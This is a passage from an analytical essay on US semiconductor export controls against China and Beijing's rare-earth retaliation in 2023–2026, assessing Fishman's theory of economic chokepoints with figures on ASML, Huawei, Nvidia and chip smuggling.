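Japan and the Netherlands took months to work out the details. Japan, without naming China, required export licences for 23 types of equipment from 23 July 2023, including machines for cleaning, etching and depositing films. The Dutch government required licences from 1 September for ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines, the NXT:2000i and later models, but let ASML complete some deliveries until the end of the year. It left out two slightly older models, the 1970i and 1980i. The US government claimed control over some sales of these models in October 2023, and the Dutch took over the licensing in September 2024.

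Chinese chipmakers used the time to buy equipment. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third. Nearly half of Tokyo Electron's revenue in the first half of 2024 came from China. American toolmakers' sales to China rose too. Much of this equipment was for ordinary chips that the controls did not cover.

### Whether Fishman's rule about allies holds

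Fishman argues that US measures usually hurt their target even without allied help, and that allies matter mainly because they keep the target from finding a substitute for the dollar. This does not hold for chip tools. A European bank that wants to defy American sanctions on Iran still needs dollars, which Washington controls. A Chinese chipmaker that loses its American suppliers can still buy from Dutch and Japanese ones, and no American company makes advanced lithography machines. Fishman's definition of a chokepoint allows for this, since it covers a coalition of close allies, but he bases his view of the allies' role on finance.

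The United States has some power to compel the Dutch and the Japanese. As GZERO Media pointed out in February 2023, it could deny ASML or Tokyo Electron components that their machines require. The light source for ASML's most advanced machines comes from San Diego. But TSMC needs ASML's machines to make Nvidia's chips, so a cut-off would also badly damage American interests. It would therefore fail Fishman's condition that using a chokepoint should do little harm to the country that controls it. The threat is useful in negotiations largely because everyone expects a settlement.

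In April 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on deep-ultraviolet machines. After that, Washington would impose its own restrictions on their companies through the foreign direct product rule. The bill would also end the servicing of machines already in China. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), more than 300 ASML systems operate there, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion. A ban on new sales would therefore have little effect at first, but without ASML's maintenance, Chinese plants would start producing more defective chips within 12 to 18 months.

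A servicing ban is probably the strongest measure still unused, and it would be expensive for ASML. The company earned a third of its €32.7 billion revenue in China in 2025, though it expected the share to fall to about a fifth in 2026. Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, estimated that a full ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent and operating income by slightly more. He also said the bill would speed up China's development of rival machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has an obvious interest in saying so, but Fishman makes the same argument about overused chokepoints.

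Relations had already soured by then. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives that Washington believed an extreme-ultraviolet machine might be operating in China, which the company denied (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). On 26 November the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that he opposed the bill's reach over foreign companies and was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop it from passing. If Congress passed it anyway, his government would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026) relays this from Bloomberg and Reuters. It was published in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that had its own reasons to highlight the dispute.

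The Dutch government wants to decide for itself, case by case, which machines to license, though it has not rejected export controls altogether. European politicians also object that Congress would restrict sales of ASML's older machines to China while Nvidia sells advanced AI chips there.

### Tightening in small steps

The controls of 2022 to 2024 are almost exactly what Fishman advises against. The bureau issued the first rules in October 2022, the allies introduced their controls the following summer, and the bureau revised the chip limits in October 2023. In December 2024 it added 140 organisations to the Entity List, restricted 24 more types of equipment, and for the first time controlled high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies an AI chip with data. It exempted Japan and the Netherlands from a new product rule on equipment because they had their own controls.

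Chinese companies benefited from each interval. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips, which the first rules had allowed. Huawei stockpiled memory from South Korean suppliers in the two years before the memory controls. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that the remaining stock, together with memory smuggled in 2025, could supply about 430,000 Huawei AI chips in 2026, more than a quarter of the company's expected output.

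But Fishman also says that each further step may have less effect than the last. The memory controls are a counterexample, because they were among the latest steps and by 2026 memory had become the main limit on Huawei's production. Tightening an old restriction probably does have less effect, because the target expected it. A restriction on something new, even a late one, can still hurt a target that has not prepared for it. The delay in imposing the memory controls reduced their effect but did not eliminate it.

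Washington also had reasons to go slowly. It could not have imposed the full set of controls in 2022 without Dutch and Japanese consent, which it did not have. Officials also could not foresee every redesign, although a chip with the A100's full computing power and a slower connection was not hard to predict, since the rule covered only chips that met thresholds for both computing power and connection speed.

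### What the controls had achieved by late 2026

The controls have had a large effect on Chinese AI chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of Epoch AI's research, estimates that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The full study puts Huawei's output at 1.5 million chips across its older and newer models, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Most of the gap comes from chip quality. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

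SMIC, which makes most of these processors, is still limited to 5- to 7-nanometre-class processes, and Epoch AI does not expect Chinese-made advanced lithography machines before 2030. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC have done better in etching and deposition. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine that could generate the light but had not yet produced a working chip.

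The shortage is visible in China's data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has the capacity of 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Horinger is not quite China's largest. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts another site in the region at 123,000 H100 equivalents, or about 11 percent of Colossus 2.

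China has plenty of electricity for such sites, but this does not make up for weak chips. On Epoch AI's figures, Horinger has 18 percent of the power of Colossus 2 and gets well under half as much computing from each megawatt. Customers are also competing for the chips Huawei can make. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips, the version with better memory, according to TechNode (2026). That is about half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek intends to run its models on them and has no current plans to use them for training.

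The gap in AI models is far smaller. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compared downloadable models with the best closed ones on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the leading downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that an American model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American downloadable model was 177 days behind. These figures leave out unreleased models, which may be further ahead. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar lag of about four months for downloadable models in general.

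A lead of three or four months is hard to call the largest possible. Chinese developers have used limited hardware efficiently, and they have also obtained Nvidia chips, some legally and some through smuggling. The lag might have been even shorter without the controls, but nobody can measure that. The lag also reflects only the quality of the best models, and a country short of chips may still struggle to run such a model for many users or to carry out as many experiments.

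Estevez and Chris McGuire, the former White House official, maintain that the controls work, and McGuire relies mainly on the gap in computing power. According to the case for keeping the controls published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Huawei's output would be less than half of Nvidia's even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027. This looks exaggerated, since on Epoch AI's estimates such an increase would put Huawei far ahead of Nvidia's current output. The more modest claim that Huawei cannot catch up this decade has good support.

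Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows China's technology industry, puts more weight on how Chinese companies have responded. Before the controls, Chinese chipmakers had little reason to risk production on unproven domestic machines when better foreign ones were available. Now they work closely with local toolmakers, which are gaining the experience they lacked. Charles Wessner, an economist who has written on the subject for CSIS, stresses the cost to American companies, which pay for research out of sales and may lose Chinese customers permanently. Lam Research expected the 2022 rules to reduce its 2023 revenue by $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

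Wessner's concern is reasonable, but the AI boom has so far hidden most of the damage. Nvidia's annual revenue rose from $27 billion to $130 billion in the two years after the first rules. Even Gina Raimondo, whose Commerce Department wrote them, told the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2024 that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand" and that investment at home mattered more. Triolo's objection is more serious for Fishman's argument because it concerns whether the chokepoint will last. It is stronger for etching and deposition machines, where Chinese firms already compete, than for lithography, where ASML's lead has so far survived Chinese spending and American pressure.

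## China's rare-earth controls, Nvidia's chip sales and the AI race, 2025–2026

Beijing had retaliated against the Huawei campaign much less than American officials had feared. In April 2025, however, as President Trump's tariffs on Chinese goods climbed towards 140 percent, it used a chokepoint of its own and began to require export licences for several rare earths. Fishman writes that this disrupted American supply chains within weeks. Ford temporarily closed the factory that makes its Explorer, and Raytheon had to look for another source of a mineral it needs for Tomahawk cruise missiles. Ganglani (2026) adds in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* that the shortages also threatened production in Europe. The Trump administration agreed to reduce its tariffs, and China suspended the restrictions.

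The second clash began with a gap in the Entity List that let a listed Chinese company keep buying American goods through an unlisted subsidiary. On 30 September 2025 the Commerce Department published the "affiliates rule", which automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. Beijing responded in October with a plan to control worldwide sales of products containing Chinese rare earths. The plan closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule, since it would bring a foreign manufacturer under Chinese law for using a single Chinese ingredient.

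Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce at Busan in South Korea at the end of October. Trump lowered tariffs, while Xi promised to pause rare-earth controls, buy soybeans and act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl. Washington also suspended the affiliates rule for a year. The two governments later extended the truce to 10 January 2027, and the Commerce Department extended the suspension to the same date in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). In 2018 the department had insisted that its order against ZTE had nothing to do with trade talks, but the suspension of the affiliates rule was tied to the trade truce.

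### $3.4 billion against $600 billion

Fishman explains China's success by comparing what each country would lose. In 2024 China earned about $3.4 billion from exports of rare earths and the magnets made from them. Researchers at the US Geological Survey estimate that losing 30 percent of the American supply of a single rare earth, neodymium, would reduce US GDP by 2.2 percent, or more than $600 billion. By these figures, the United States would lose over $175 for every dollar of Chinese exports. The true ratio would be higher, because the $3.4 billion includes sales to every country and China could cut off only the United States.

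However, this compares one year's export revenue with a modelled loss across an entire economy, for which Fishman gives no duration. Neodymium itself is worth very little compared with $600 billion, so nearly all of the loss must come from factories that stop because they lack magnets. The size of the loss therefore depends on how long those factories take to find another supplier or redesign their products. The 2025 episode is a poor check on the estimate because Washington made a deal before the shortage had spread very far. The comparison also leaves out possible US retaliation.

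Fishman's conclusion would hold even if the estimate were a hundred times too high. The American loss would then be about $6 billion, still more than China earns from all its rare-earth exports. Rare earths therefore meet his condition that a chokepoint should hurt the target far more than the country that controls it.

### The dispute with Adam Posen

The economist Adam Posen argued in *Foreign Affairs* in April 2025 that China has "escalation dominance" over the United States, meaning it can answer every American economic weapon with a stronger one. In Fishman's summary, Posen wants Washington to seek détente until the United States depends less on critical Chinese goods. Fishman says this view has become conventional wisdom in Washington. Some Trump officials have justified their caution with Deng Xiaoping's advice to "hide your strength, bide your time".

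Fishman replies that the most powerful American chokepoints, such as the dollar, advanced semiconductor technology and jet engines, are much harder to escape than China's. Refining rare earths is expensive and dirty, but other countries know how to do it. As in his argument about ZTE, he thinks the United States lacks political will rather than leverage, and he warns that giving up in advance would hand Beijing a veto over American policy.

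Much of the disagreement is about speed, because a chokepoint that is hard to replace can still act slowly. Losing Nvidia's chips holds back a Chinese AI company over several years, while losing magnets stopped an American car factory within weeks. In a confrontation that lasts one summer, the faster weapon may matter more, even if the slower one eventually does more damage. Fishman's reply is stronger for the dollar, since banks can cut off a customer almost at once. But cutting China's largest banks off from the dollar would also greatly harm the United States and its allies, which is presumably why no president has tried it.

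Fishman's point about political will also partly supports Posen's argument. He writes that the outcome of an economic war depends on which side has "the greater capacity to withstand it", and that low tolerance for pain is America's Achilles heel. If so, a government that always backs down first is the weaker side in practice, regardless of what it could do in theory. Rush Doshi, who directs China strategy at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Beijing drew this lesson. In the council's December 2025 briefing, *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*, he said China learned from the April retreat that it had "figured out the Trump administration's number", and that it used the same tactic again in the autumn.

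Posen and Fishman agree that the United States should depend less on China, but they differ over what to do in the meantime. Reducing that dependence could take a long time. A typical rare-earth mine takes nine years to reach production, and even Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's optimistic estimate for breaking China's hold on rare earths is two years. Posen would avoid a confrontation during that time, while Fishman would openly prepare for one.

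### How Fishman would make the United States harder to hurt

Fishman wants spare capacity outside China that could expand quickly in a crisis, much as China's own payment system could. He considers replacing every Chinese product ruinously expensive and unnecessary. For rare earths, he supports the Trump administration's proposed trade zone for critical minerals, in which the European Union, Japan and other allies would set minimum prices, coordinate finance for mines and refineries, and agree to buy from one another on stable terms. Without minimum prices, China could flood the market and bankrupt a new mine before it had recovered its costs. He would extend the model to medicines, batteries and other goods in which China has a chokepoint. When Beijing sanctioned Skydio, the largest American drone maker, the company had to ration batteries to one per drone.

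The plan requires allies to trust Washington, and Fishman thinks presidents have made it harder for them to do so. In the year before his essay, Trump sanctioned a Brazilian supreme court judge, the president of Colombia and several judges of the International Criminal Court, and threatened to end all trade with Spain for refusing to let the US use its bases in the Iran war. Most of these actions were legal, which is why Fishman wants Congress to limit the president's sanctions powers.

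Fishman also wants to reduce the hardship that economic conflicts cause at home. After Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 and oil prices rose, the Trump administration eased sanctions on Russian oil and, although it was at war with Iran, lifted them on about 140 million barrels of Iranian oil. Fishman concludes that presidents would have more freedom if the economy depended less on oil, and that they should do more to persuade voters that a particular economic fight is worth the hardship. Neither step would have helped with Ford's magnet shortage in 2025.

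### The H200 and the two camps

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China and that the US government would take a 25 percent fee. The H200 was the best chip of Nvidia's previous generation, and the newer Blackwell chips remained barred. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, called the H200 six times better than the best chip then available to China.

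Fishman treats the H200 decision as part of the American retreat. After the October clash, he writes, Washington withdrew its new rules and "began easing restrictions" on Nvidia's advanced chips. Doshi disputes the connection. He told the Council on Foreign Relations briefing that Trump approved the H200 weeks after Busan, when the bargain over soybeans and minerals was already complete, largely because of lobbying in and around the administration. The easing had also begun before the clash, when Trump allowed sales of the weaker H20 in the summer of 2025, and Doshi says Beijing had not asked for that either. The rare-earth crisis may well have made the administration more accommodating in general, as Doshi believes, but the H200 sale is weak evidence that China can obtain chips by threatening to withhold minerals.

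Chip sales raise the dilemma that Fishman sees over Taiwan, which is whether to let China grow dependent and threaten to cut it off, or to cut it off now. He writes that attrition does little once a war has started unless the war is long, so waiting for an invasion would be too late for it. The administration is divided along the same lines. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other hawks want tighter controls to slow Chinese AI, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has talked about getting China "addicted" to American chips. Fishman says that "both perspectives have logic" and that the choice depends on the goal. He does not say which goal he favors, although this is the most important decision in chip policy and he has firm opinions on most others.

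Selling chips is a poor way to create the dependence that deterrence requires, so his general advice to rebuild deterrence supports Lutnick's camp less than it might seem to. An H200 keeps working for years after deliveries stop, so a Chinese company that expects a cut-off can stockpile. Jessica Brandt, another speaker at the briefing, suggested renting computing power to China instead, because an American provider could end access at any time and each renewal would be a new chance to negotiate. She doubted that either policy would stop Beijing from developing its own chips. Michael Horowitz, who also spoke, pointed out that Chinese industries had used subsidies and stolen technology to escape foreign dominance in many products.

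All four experts at the briefing opposed the sale, so the briefing presents only one side. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nvidia, Chinese Espionage, and the AI Race* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the controls backfired by driving Chinese companies to invest in their own AI, and that the United States should want the whole world to build on its technology. McGuire accepts the goal of spreading American technology but objects that American chips help a competitor when they run a Chinese model in a Chinese data centre. He would rather export access to American models on American cloud services.

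### AI models as a future chokepoint

Fishman has a similar hope. He writes that if the United States keeps its lead in AI, models from Silicon Valley could become the backbone of global business and give Washington "another chokepoint of extraordinary reach". His essay treats AI as a source of national advantage and does not discuss AI safety.

AI models are not yet a chokepoint by Fishman's conditions. American companies make the best ones, but in December 2026 the leading Chinese downloadable model was only about three months behind. A foreign company that lost access to an American model could switch to a slightly weaker one, and nobody can take back a model it has already downloaded. It would still need chips to run the model, so for now American control over chips probably matters more than control over models. This could change if the gap between American and Chinese models grows,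 or if companies build so much of their business around one model that switching becomes slow and costly.

Washington has also given up a legal tool it might have used. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that also created an export-control category for certain model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally abolished most of it in November 2026, including the category for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

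Cloud computing suggests how other countries might react to such a chokepoint. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle have more than 70 percent of the world market. Fishman says Washington has not yet exploited cloud services, but European governments are already paying for domestic alternatives because they fear that it might. If a president talked about American AI models as a weapon, businesses abroad would have good reason not to rely on them.

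### Megaspeed and the smuggling of Nvidia chips

Both strategies for Taiwan assume that the US government knows roughly how many chips China has, but by late 2026 it did not. In the most prominent case, the Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company spun out of a Chinese firm, helped Chinese companies evade the controls. Megaspeed has reportedly bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips since June 2024. It denies wrongdoing.

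*After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) draws on *New York Times* reporting to describe Megaspeed's early history. In October 2023 the Commerce Department barred sales of AI chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later a new Singapore company took ownership of Megaspeed, which became a certified Nvidia cloud provider four days after that. Megaspeed had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a large commitment from Alibaba and billions of dollars in financing. Suppliers could ship to it without a licence because on paper it was Singaporean.

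Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent the most advanced chips in data centres outside China, so they did not always need to smuggle them. Some of what Megaspeed did may therefore have been lawful, and the number of chips that physically reached China is still unknown. In *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026), Jing Yang of The Information describes a "$7.5 billion chip gap" that points to other intermediaries besides Megaspeed.

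The case became a political crisis when news organisations reported that Huang had had a relationship with a Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. Huang resigned on 12 November. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November after Trump pressed for his return (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). Trump cited the attorney general's assurance that officials had nothing to suggest Huang had broken the law. He also said that the directors "decided to do what we wanted them to do".

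### The November rule, Shenzhen and the Senate

Between the resignation and the reinstatement, the Commerce Department restricted the renting of chips. Under a rule in force since 19 November, exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based in China or have a Chinese parent. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at a combined score of 12 million on the measure used in the 2022 rules. An A100 scores 4,992, so the limit equals about 2,400 A100s or 760 H200s. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above that threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts many American-owned buyers.

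Lutnick's department issued the rule, but its own announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule restricts the rental of computing power, which closes a large loophole and so makes sense as a measure of attrition. It fits badly with deterrence, because Washington could have cut off rentals at any time but cannot take back the H200s it now allows China to buy.

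The rule appeared days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, at their third summit of the year. China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction", but the meeting went ahead and the truce held. This is evidence against the strongest version of Posen's claim, that Beijing can always answer with something worse, but only modest evidence, because China had other ways to apply pressure. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that in September, when the two sides extended the truce by two months, American officials were already complaining that rare-earth deliveries were falling short.

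The Shenzhen summit settled little. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says that Trump and Xi agreed to establish basic safety guardrails for AI and to maintain the truce, but gives few details of what the guardrails would require. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from the three meetings.

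On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", which he and Nvidia had long denied. He said Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025 but cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). McGuire writes that Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after June 2025, and that Huang would not or could not say how many it had received in total. McGuire blames a system that leaves enforcement to private companies, a weakness Fishman had acknowledged in 2025.

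The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). McGuire expects Congress to pass the MATCH Act, on chipmaking machines, and the AI Overwatch Act by the end of the year. The AI Overwatch Act would write the ban on selling Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months. Trump could then no longer offer Xi those chips in return for rare earths, but he also could not use the prospect of lifting the ban to bargain for anything else.
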